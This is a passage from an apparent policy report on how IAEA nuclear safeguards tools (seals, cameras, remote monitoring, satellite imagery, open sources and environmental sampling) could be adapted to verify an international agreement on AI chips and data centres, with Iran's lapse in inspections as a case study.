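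Sealing every item in a large store separately is slow, so the agency has started using laser curtains, which detect anyone or anything entering a defined area. By the end of 2024 it had them at five facilities in four states.

### Cameras and radiation monitors

The IAEA's cameras take still pictures at intervals instead of filming. Gabor Hadfi, who heads the agency's surveillance team, explained in an IAEA article that stills save battery power and are easier to analyse. The interval depends on how quickly someone could remove the material. The camera must take at least two pictures of a moving object so that reviewers can see which way it went. The pictures can be further apart where someone would need to install a crane to remove the material.

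Software picks out the images that show movement, and inspectors compare these with the operations the plant has reported. By mid-2025 the agency had also authorised image analysis based on deep learning, a form of AI, at seven facilities in Canada. It reports that this saves inspectors substantial reviewing time.

The agency has battery-powered lamps so that its cameras can still see when the lights fail. Where inspectors would have trouble reaching the material to measure it again, they often use two devices that work on different principles, such as a seal and a camera, so a single trick or fault should not defeat both.

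Radiation monitors cover what cameras cannot see. At CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that operators can refuel while it is running, detectors count bundles of spent fuel on their way to the pond and register their direction of travel, even when two bundles pass together. Another detector monitors the openings that fuel would not normally go through and shows only whether any fuel has passed.

The number of IAEA cameras has grown from about 1,000 in 2011 to nearly 1,400 in 2025. In the year to June 2025, cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors worked without a failure in more than 99.9 per cent of uses, which is how the IAEA measures their availability.

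### Links to Vienna and sharing with the host

Since 1997, some of this equipment has sent its data to IAEA headquarters or a regional office. By 2010 the agency had connected 140 surveillance systems and 93 radiation monitoring systems. Later figures, reproduced by the American Nuclear Society without a specified year, list 137 facilities under remote monitoring. The data travel over encrypted connections. Every night the agency's computers also collect reports on the equipment's condition, so that technicians notice a failing camera before an inspector finds that it has stopped working. At most sites the connection costs about as much per month as a household internet line.

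The host state may worry about what a foreign monitoring device is recording, and the inspectorate may worry that the host has altered the device or its data. The IAEA guards against tampering partly by having an independent body look for weaknesses in every type of seal and unattended monitor it uses. Its newer cameras also keep their sensitive parts inside an electronically sealed core, so technicians from the host state can replace other parts without touching the data.

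The cameras also use public-key cryptography. Each camera signs its images with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The host's officials can therefore hold the same images as the IAEA and confirm that they are genuine. If both sides shared a single secret key, anyone able to check an image could also fake one. Several national authorities have supplied some of the cameras themselves.

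Sharing data also creates a risk that an operator who sees the inspectors' data first could write a declaration to fit it. In 2009 the IAEA introduced an automated system to prevent this. The agency releases its data for a facility only after the operator or the state has sent its declaration in encrypted form and the system has checked it. The deputy director general for safeguards has to approve each sharing arrangement.

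An AI inspectorate could adopt nearly all of this. American and Chinese officials could watch the same signed images from a data hall in either country, and neither would need to trust the other's copy. They would still need to agree on who builds and who tests the cameras.

### Iran: what happens when monitoring stops

In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, including the additional protocol. Cameras the agency had installed under the deal kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed cameras. The agency began reinstalling some in the spring of 2023. It was unclear whether Iran would hand over the new recordings, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Reports Point to Reinstallation of IAEA Surveillance Cameras in Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

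The agency never closed that gap. Since February 2021, its inspectors have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Five years later, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA could not say how many centrifuges Iran has. New cameras in the workshops would not solve this, because they could not show what left while there were no cameras.

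Inspectors kept a much better record of the uranium itself until June 2025. Of the estimated 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, the agency had verified 432.9 kg. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to pull out all its inspectors.

For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. On 30 July it told Iran that verification was overdue. By November it acknowledged in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the bombed sites. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn, but new American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped their work again. Satellite images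 had meanwhile shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

In June 2026, after an interim agreement between the United States and Iran, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that if inspectors got back in, they would first check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). A broken seal would be harder to interpret than usual, since a bomb could have broken it.

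Inspectors would also want to measure the uranium before anyone dilutes it, which the interim agreement calls for. Matthew Sharp, a former White House official, explained in RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026) that if inspectors measure the material first, they can calculate roughly how much diluted uranium to expect. If Iran dilutes it alone, they cannot easily work out how much it started with. Suppose Iran diluted 400 kg and hid about 40 kg. The diluted product would look normal, and the hidden uranium would contain about 24 kg of uranium-235, nearly one significant quantity.

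None of this has happened yet. By mid-November 2026 the agency had still not returned to the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). It also had no baseline for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect the plant the next day, but the bombing began that day. It still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

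Fighting in Ukraine has also kept inspectors away from some facilities, but the IAEA credits its seals, cameras and remote data collection with helping to maintain continuity of knowledge. This equipment can make up for the absence of inspectors for a long time, as long as the host lets it run and someone eventually gets in to check it.

Losing track of chips could do lasting harm even if inspectors later found every chip in its place, because the operator could have trained a model in the meantime and copied it anywhere. If inspectors ever find all of Iran's enriched uranium in its old containers, by contrast, their loss of access will have done little lasting harm. By November 2026 they had been without access for about 17 months. In that time, 20,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed could do about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

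### The same devices in a data centre

The following table gives a rough judgement of how well each device would carry over.

| Device | Use in a data centre | Where, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Passive seals | Unchanged | Crates of spare chips, unused racks, doors that staff rarely open |
| Electronic seals | Adapted | Racks in use, if auditors compare openings with repair records |
| Laser curtains | Unchanged in locked stores, adapted elsewhere | Busy halls would set them off all day |
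| Cameras | Adapted | Exits and loading docks, with pictures at short intervals |
| Image-review software | Adapted | It would have to learn what normal work in a data centre looks like |
| Radiation monitors | Not at all | Chips give off no telltale radiation |
| Signed data and remote links | Unchanged | The method does not depend on what the camera is pointing at |

Passive seals would be most useful for chips not in use. If 30,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were in sealed crates awaiting installation, inspectors who found the seals and crates intact could leave those chips out of their sample. They would then need about 12,000 checks instead of 17,100 to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 16 of the remaining chips were missing.

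Racks in use are harder to seal because technicians keep opening them. A site with 100,000 chips might replace about 450 of them a year, and fans, cables and power supplies fail too. If all repairs together required 4,500 openings a year, or about 12 a day, single-use seals would be impractical, because the site would use nearly a fifth as many seals in a year as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025.

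Electronic seals are a better fit because staff can reuse them. With four servers to a rack, the site would need about 3,100 seals. The IAEA's standard model can be connected in chains of up to 32, so inspectors could read them all through about 100 connections. The agency already lets operators attach these seals, as long as an inspector verifies them before anyone removes them. For repairs, an AI inspectorate would also have to let the operator open the seals and rely on their logs.

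Suppose the log shows that someone opened a rack for 25 minutes at 3:10 a.m. The auditor would look for a repair record from that time listing the serial numbers of the failed chip and its replacement. The failed chip should be in a sealed scrap crate, and the chips now in the rack should pass the cryptographic identity check. The seal alone could not show what the technician carried away, but an operator who wanted to steal a chip would have to falsify several records and make them agree.

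Cameras have a similar problem. According to the IAEA's manual, they are most effective in storage areas where few activities could be mistaken for the removal of material. A spent fuel pond usually fits this description, but people in a data hall move equipment all the time. It therefore makes sense to put cameras at the exits, where they can record everything that leaves.

Even there, the cameras would have to take pictures more often. A person walking through a doorway crosses four metres of the camera's view in about three seconds, so the camera would need to take a picture at least every second and a half or so to capture them twice. The IAEA's newer cameras can take one picture a second, which is just fast enough. At that rate, an older model with room for 150,000 pictures would fill up in less than two days, compared with about 17 months at one picture every five minutes. A motion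 trigger would help a good deal.

Even a sharp camera image would not show a chip inside a bag. Radiation detectors could catch someone carrying spent fuel past them, but chips have no comparable signature, and a thief could peel off an electronic tag. Guards would have to search or X-ray bags at the door, as airports do. Nuclear inspectors have no special advantage in this ordinary security work.

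At research reactors, the IAEA measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much power the reactor has produced. The same instrument might be useful for measuring the heat from a water-cooled data hall, although inspectors could learn little about what the chips were computing from the amount of heat alone.

### Sealed enclosures around chips

A more ambitious idea is to protect each chip individually. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure second processor sits beside the AI chip and can, for example, record the contents of the chip's memory or limit which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure protects the equipment and might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design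 and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

The IAEA's electronic seals already contain the basic elements of such an enclosure: a foil that detects drilling, switches that detect opening, and keys that erase themselves. People who have designed and tested these seals would have relevant skills. But a seal uses so little power that it runs for two years on two AA batteries, while an H100 gives off up to 700 watts of heat. The enclosure must let that heat out without letting in a drill or a probe. As Ansari points out, nobody has yet published how much the second processor would slow the chip down, and the design concentrates all the security in one place.

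False alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand destroyed its chip by mistake each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, and inspectors would have to decide whether each loss was an accident or a failed attempt to break in. An enclosure that only recorded suspected tampering would avoid destroying chips by mistake.

Ansari recommends the second approach, in which governance hardware aims to make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, instead of impossible. This seems more realistic when the suspected cheat is a government with its own laboratories. But it works only if the evidence reaches inspectors in time. A thousand missing H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so under an agreement with that threshold, a passive seal that inspectors check once a year could reveal tampering too late. An electronic seal that reports every night would leave inspectors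 about four weeks to act.

Another design might limit the damage if a state expelled inspectors. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie to scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which counts down an allowance of computation and can shut off an essential part of the chip. With 10,000 blocks, they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. A state that broke off cooperation would get no new licences, and its chips would stop once they had used up their allowance. The IAEA has no comparable way to stop a state from using its uranium. But there are no working prototypes of these on-chip mechanisms, and they would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

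### Location checks

Chips could also report roughly where they are. A computer at a known place can time the random-number exchange that confirms a chip's identity. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 3 milliseconds must have come from within 300 km:

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the computer is in Frankfurt, that circle includes parts of France and Belgium. The check can show that a chip is not on another continent, but not which building it is in. Operators can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply might only mean that the network is congested.

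Timing also helps against an operator who forwards the random number to a genuine chip abroad. If that chip is 3,000 km away, the detour adds at least 30 milliseconds. Timing does not help if someone has extracted the chip's secret key, because a small computer in Frankfurt could then answer for a chip anywhere in the world. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem. They expect chips to need better protection against tampering before a treaty could rely on location checks, although a separate processor beside existing chips might be enough.

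This appeals to governments because no foreign inspector has to enter the building. The IAEA has had little reason to develop anything similar, because its inspectors already know the location and attach their devices there.

### Inspectors, chip counts and cameras

If an agreement came soon, it would have to do without most of the new hardware. For this case, Scher and Thiergart propose a low-technology option in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. States could start immediately if they were willing to grant access. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

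Keeping the count valid between visits is the part of an AI inspectorate's work that would most resemble the IAEA's. With almost no change to the agency's procedure, inspectors would verify an initial declaration, attach devices, and return to check the stock against the devices. Most of the equipment exists, though an AI site would need faster cameras and more electronic seals than a nuclear site. The weak point is that chips are small. A camera at the exit makes it hard to remove racks by the lorryload but does much less to stop someone taking one chip at a time, so inspectors would depend on later counts to find such losses.

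The pictures, like the count, would also show only where the chips are, not what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart consider showing that no large training run has taken place a separate and difficult problem. Someone on another continent could also use the chips over a network without anything passing the cameras.

Inspectors might have to put cameras in many small data centres as well as the few enormous ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, and that a state trying to hide such a run would probably spread it out in this way. Inspectors would need to install the cameras before the operator had any reason to move equipment, because cameras can't record what happened before they were installed.

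Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres, which they expect to be hard. Their option therefore depends on preventing smuggling. It does little about chips that are already unaccounted for, because inspectors cannot attach seals or install cameras until they know which building the chips are in.

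## Looking for undeclared sites: satellite images and open sources

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a secret nuclear program alongside its declared one. Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The IAEA had checked Iraq's accounts for years without noticing, because the accounts cover only the material a state declares.

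Iraq's agreement let the agency verify material at known facilities but let it do very little to follow up suspicions about other places. Governments responded by negotiating the additional protocol, which states began adopting in 1997. A state with a protocol must also tell the agency about its uranium mines and mills, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and the non-nuclear buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some conditions, almost any other location in the country.

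The longer list is useful even if a state leaves something off it. States rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant, so an omission is strong evidence that something is wrong. But companies often avoid publicising their data centres for commercial reasons, so an undeclared one would suggest cheating only if an AI agreement obliged states to declare every site above some size.

### Three streams of information

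In state evaluation, the IAEA continually compares everything it knows about a country. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides this information into three streams: the state's own reports; what the agency collects itself, mostly through inspections; and a third stream that includes open sources, the agency's databases and information that other states volunteer. Analysts check each stream against the others.

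Suppose inspectors find less plutonium in a country's nuclear waste than they expected. This could be a measurement problem, or the country could have taken some waste to a secret plant and extracted the plutonium. If another government has also reported selling the country equipment suitable for such a plant, and a satellite image shows a new, undeclared building, the agency has good reason to ask for a visit.

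The same comparison would work for chips. A state might declare 100,000 chips at three sites, and inspectors might find all of them. But if exporters' records showed that 130,000 had entered the country, and a satellite image showed a fourth site with a lot of cooling equipment, the auditors would know to ask about the other 30,000 chips and the fourth site.

Under the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme, states can also send more trade data than they have to, for instance on uranium ore concentrate, and can report every month or quarter instead of once a year. Similar reporting could be useful for chips, which change hands much faster than most nuclear material.

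### How the IAEA uses images and open sources

The IAEA has its own satellite imagery analysts and acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025. That is about two for each facility or other location where it worked in the field in 2024, though it presumably looks at some places far more often than others. An analyst can pick out buildings, fences, gates, roads, vehicles and earthworks in a sharp image of a reactor or similar industrial site, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. If a new roof appears on a nuclear site, the analyst can check whether the state declared the building.

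The agency keeps written sources in a database called the Open Source Information System. Software searches the internet for keywords about nuclear technology and collects news, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers, social media posts and video. New items arrive twice a day. The software tags each one with the country, the facility, the publisher and the relevant stage of nuclear fuel production, and predicts how useful it will be.

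Analysts then go through the items by hand, discard the irrelevant ones and correct the tags. Each analyst covers a group of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this. The remaining items go into the annual reviews.

According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the agency also uses machine learning to analyse satellite images and scientific publications. The laboratory warns that AI can also produce fake information, including manipulated satellite images. Buying images of an important site from more than one supplier would give some protection.

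### How good is the record?

Baker reviews the verification of three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and test bans. Baker concludes that in each case the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. For the IAEA, that system is comprehensive agreements supplemented by additional protocols.

The claim is accurate but rests on very few tests. Baker describes additional protocols as nearly untested against secret weapons programmes, and finds that only one state, Iran, pursued such a programme while applying an additional protocol. The agency did discover undeclared activities there, and found traces of man-made uranium at all three suspected locations it visited. But other states had told it about at least some of these locations, and it is unclear how long the activities had gone unnoticed. A single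 detection is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that missed half of all secret programmes would still have an even chance of catching the only one it faced.

Comprehensive agreements without protocols have a much worse record. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under them, and the agency failed to notice. Israel bombed a building in Syria several years before the agency concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor. The agency did have some successes, such as in North Korea, where its first inspections showed that the state had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

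The record for declared facilities is better. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. This suggests that inspections deter cheating at declared sites and that states wanting to cheat do it elsewhere.

Some secret weapons programmes may also have gone undetected. Baker thinks that few such programmes have succeeded without the world finding out, partly because a bomb brings deterrence and prestige only if others know about it, and partly because new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason applies less to AI, because a government could get a great deal of use from a secretly trained model without telling anyone it existed.

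Baker also considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding undeclared nuclear sites. The IAEA analyses its own information, but it has no independent method for finding secret sites as thorough as its checks on declared ones. Governments share intelligence voluntarily and inconsistently. The IAEA's role is largely to investigate these tips, because other countries are more likely to believe its findings than a rival's spies.

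An AI inspectorate would probably depend on tips too. The United States and China have some of the best satellites and intelligence services, but they also have most of the chips, so much of the information about each would come from the other. The inspectorate would need enough analysts of its own to tell a good tip from a false accusation.

Even with help from governments, the IAEA is slow to rule out secret activity. In 2019, it was still evaluating whether 62 of the 131 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared material. In 2025, the figure was 63 of 138.

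### Which data centres can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection is much harder below that size. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an AI agreement to fail as compute thresholds come down, before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones.

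The main difference is the cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand outside the building or on its roof. At around 10 megawatts, operators typically use cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, or large water-cooled refrigeration machines called chillers. Both make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts.

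A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers next to a building that small stands out. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
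| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Similar units on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

The 10-megawatt figure also draws on a small test by Joshua Clymer, who made a program to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test does not show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or more determined researchers may be able to find smaller sites.

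Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than finding one in a large country. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the country had five hidden sites, analysts would have to check about 200 false alarms for each real site. The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten for this reason. Its study is by a trained imagery analyst, who concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that finding even these from scratch may not be feasible, because their buildings can look too generic.

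Some large sites also lack the usual equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a standard Amazon design that has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Such a building would probably use well over 10 megawatts, so the 10-megawatt rule has exceptions, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

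### What fits below 10 megawatts

Running at 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^27 in eight years. Satellites could therefore be a good safeguard against a single hidden site if an agreement set its threshold at 10^27 FLOP. If the threshold were 10^24 or 10^25, an operator could break the rules at a site that satellites would probably miss.

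The amount of computing that 10 megawatts can power also depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of 1,019,000 H100 chips and uses 824 megawatts for its computing equipment. At that efficiency, 10 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 12,400 H100s. With the less efficient Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, 10 megawatts would power the equivalent of only about 4,800.

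This number will probably grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. If both trends continued, computing per megawatt at record-holding sites would double about every 23 months. The same small building could then hold twice as much computing in two years without needing more cooling equipment that a satellite could see.

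### Electricity and other signals

Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night, while data centres use a large and fairly constant amount. Inspectors with access to utility records could look for this pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023. Inspectors could manage to check that many, though the estimate is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

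Other businesses use electricity in the same way. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. To find a data centre that draws only 100 kilowatts, inspectors would have to distinguish it from millions of ordinary commercial customers. They would also need the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own power plant might not appear in the utility's records.

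Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with images, because a building that looks ordinary might still use a suspicious amount of electricity. They treat the two methods as independent, which seems too optimistic. A factory that uses a lot of power often needs a lot of cooling too, so both methods would flag it. The combination would work better for ruling out warehouses than for ruling out heavy industry.

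Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but they need permission to fly over the country. Intercepting network traffic is of limited use, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground, but they have to be close by, so they are better for confirming a suspected site than for searching a country.

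### How much have researchers found?

Epoch AI's public database gives some idea of what a small organisation can find without any right of entry. In its early months, the project had located sites with 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites in its database had 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database now covers 99 sites.

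The researchers usually start from a news report, a company announcement or a rumour, then look for the site in satellite images. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land and large buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell data centres from warehouses and factories, they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Planning and pollution permits can then supply the address, the number of generators and sometimes the blueprints.

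Epoch AI has not located 54 per cent of capacity, mostly because it gives priority to large, recent sites and has concentrated on the United States, rather than because the sites are deliberately hidden. Its success in the United States is a poor guide to what inspectors could find in a country that publishes no permits and controls its press.

It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, mainly from chip makers' financial statements and analysts' estimates. It found that five American companies owned 71 per cent of all AI computing capacity by the end of 2025. But *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where the chips are or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the chips they use. The estimates for China also leave out smuggled chips, the ones an inspectorate would most want to find.

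### Reading images of a Chinese data centre

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, shows how analysts follow a site over time. Huawei is building this data centre near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Images show workers clearing land in three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Two of the zones later had enough cooling for AI chips. Epoch AI left the third out of its estimate because it had too little.

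By June 2025 the first building was complete, and satellite images showed coloured streaks over some of its cooling fans. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the image. Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating.

An image from March 2026 showed water vapour above the first building's cooling towers but none above those of a newer building, where a crane was still standing. By May the newer building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front of it. A third building was operating by August. Epoch AI then estimated that the site used 170 megawatts for computing and had computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips.

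To get from fans to megawatts, Epoch AI uses data on hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

computing power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gave almost exactly the same capacity. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

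Epoch AI expects four out of five power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that would mean between about 120 and 240 megawatts. The number of chips is less certain because it also depends on which chips Huawei installed and how many racks are full. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks are full, based on a reported figure for the area. If all were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

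Images like these could show that a state had declared a 20-megawatt site as a 2-megawatt one, but inspectors would still have to count the chips to find that 1,000 were missing from a site of 100,000.

### What imagery analysts could bring

The table below compares the main clues in the two fields.

| Clue | Nuclear sites | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Cooling towers or water channels at large reactors, but little at centrifuge plants | Fans and chillers beside or on top of the building |
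| Electricity | Power lines leading away from a power reactor | Substation and rows of backup generators |
| Construction | Excavation, tunnels, thick concrete structures | Land clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, then cooling equipment |
| Operation | Vapour, vehicles | Vapour, coloured streaks over fans, parked cars |
| Similar-looking sites | Other power stations, chemical plants | Warehouses, factories, cryptocurrency mines |

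Large AI data centres are probably easier to find than centrifuge plants, which can be small, use little power and fit inside a mountain. But data centres are harder to identify than large reactors because so many other buildings resemble them.

An IAEA analyst would already know how to compare images from different dates, judge how far construction has progressed and check an official account against what they show. The Federation of American Scientists describes a discrepancy in the United Arab Emirates that such an analyst could have spotted with little extra training. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August.

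Estimating the capacity of a data centre requires more specialised knowledge. Epoch AI's mistake in Wisconsin came from misidentifying one kind of cooling equipment, and an analyst who had mainly studied reactors might make several such mistakes at first. A few months working alongside data centre engineers would probably help more than further training in satellite imagery.

The same companies photograph nuclear sites and data centres, so contracts for images would need almost no changes. Four images a year of each of 1,325 data centres would total 5,300, nearly twice as many as the IAEA acquired for all its work in 2025. At $1,000 each, they would cost $5.3 million. The agency's whole verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, according to Baker. Chinese officials might also want images from Chinese satellites, since Vantor is American and Airbus is European.

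Searching a whole country in detail would be far more expensive. The cheapest paid images cost about $15 per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million. Analysts can reduce the cost by starting with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have a ten-metre resolution, enough to show cleared land and large buildings. They would then buy sharper images of suspicious sites. They need a resolution of about 50 centimetres to identify cooling equipment and 30 centimetres or better to count small fans.

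The open-source database would need new keywords, such as chip deliveries, electricity contracts and orders for electrical transformers, but the twice-daily collection and manual review could stay the same. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a public version for AI without waiting for a treaty. Assigning each analyst a group of countries, as the IAEA does, would also be useful, because substations, permits and company announcements differ a good deal between countries.

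### If a state is hiding its chips

Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They say the uncertainty is large and that they have not investigated concealment thoroughly. The true detection limit depends on what intelligence agencies can do, and little of that is public.

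The people who build and run a site may be harder to hide than the site itself. A large site needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might report it. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest protecting and rewarding those who do. Smaller sites have fewer employees, so this method also works less well for them.

In nuclear arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them. Some treaties also required a state to open the roofs over its missiles so that satellites could see them. An AI agreement could similarly forbid operators to cover cooling equipment or build data centres underground. Analysts who found a covered site would then have evidence of a violation without proving what was inside.

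The search would be easier if inspectors already tracked new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the inspectorate would then need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no more could be hidden later. This assumes that the tracking works perfectly. If smugglers kept diverting chips, the search would have to continue.

Inspectors would eventually have to visit a suspicious building, and 24 hours' notice might be too long. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would have about 125 servers, which a well-prepared crew could probably load onto a few lorries overnight. The cooling equipment would be much harder to remove, so inspectors might find an empty hall that still had a megawatt of cooling with no obvious purpose.

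## Testing samples: nuclear laboratories and chip examination

Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot from a building even after it has been emptied. In October 2003 an IAEA team visited three places at an industrial complex in western Tehran that published reports had linked to uranium enrichment. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the team saw no enrichment work but took environmental samples. In environmental sampling, inspectors collect traces, usually by wiping surfaces, and laboratories analyse them for signs of nuclear activity.

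The idea came from Iraq in the 1990s, where bombing had destroyed a nuclear facility and inspectors could not take ordinary samples. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes how the inspectors instead wiped items from the wreckage with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The agency made the method a regular safeguards measure in 1996.

### Why the traces last

Sampling works because every process, however tightly sealed, releases some material, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across settle on walls, floors and tools. Cleaning removes most of them but does not change the rest, and a laboratory needs only a few.

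A uranium oxide particle of that size contains only about four trillionths of a gram of uranium, but that is still about ten billion atoms. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Time in a reactor creates isotopes that natural uranium practically lacks. The IAEA's equipment manual gives these approximate figures for single particles:

| Particle | Uranium-235 atoms | Uranium-238 atoms | Uranium-236 atoms | Plutonium-239 atoms |
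|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 72 million | 9.9 billion | Practically none | None |
| Natural uranium after a short time in a reactor | 64 million | 9.9 billion | 1.2 million | 5.5 million |
| Highly enriched uranium (93 per cent) | 9.3 billion | 600 million | Under 1 million | None |

Reprocessing plants leave traces of plutonium and of radioactive by-products such as caesium-137. In principle, laboratories can also measure a particle's age from the thorium-230 that builds up as its uranium decays. The highly enriched particle in the table would contain about 2,800 thorium-230 atoms after ten years. Laboratories are still developing ways to date single uranium particles.

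### From a cotton cloth to a result

An inspector carries a sealed kit containing two pairs of gloves, six to ten cotton cloths, plastic bags, and aluminium foil to use as a clean work surface. The cloths are usually ten centimetres square, according to Spectroscopy (2025). Staff prepare the kits in a clean room at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, because a speck of uranium from an earlier inspection could lead to a false accusation.

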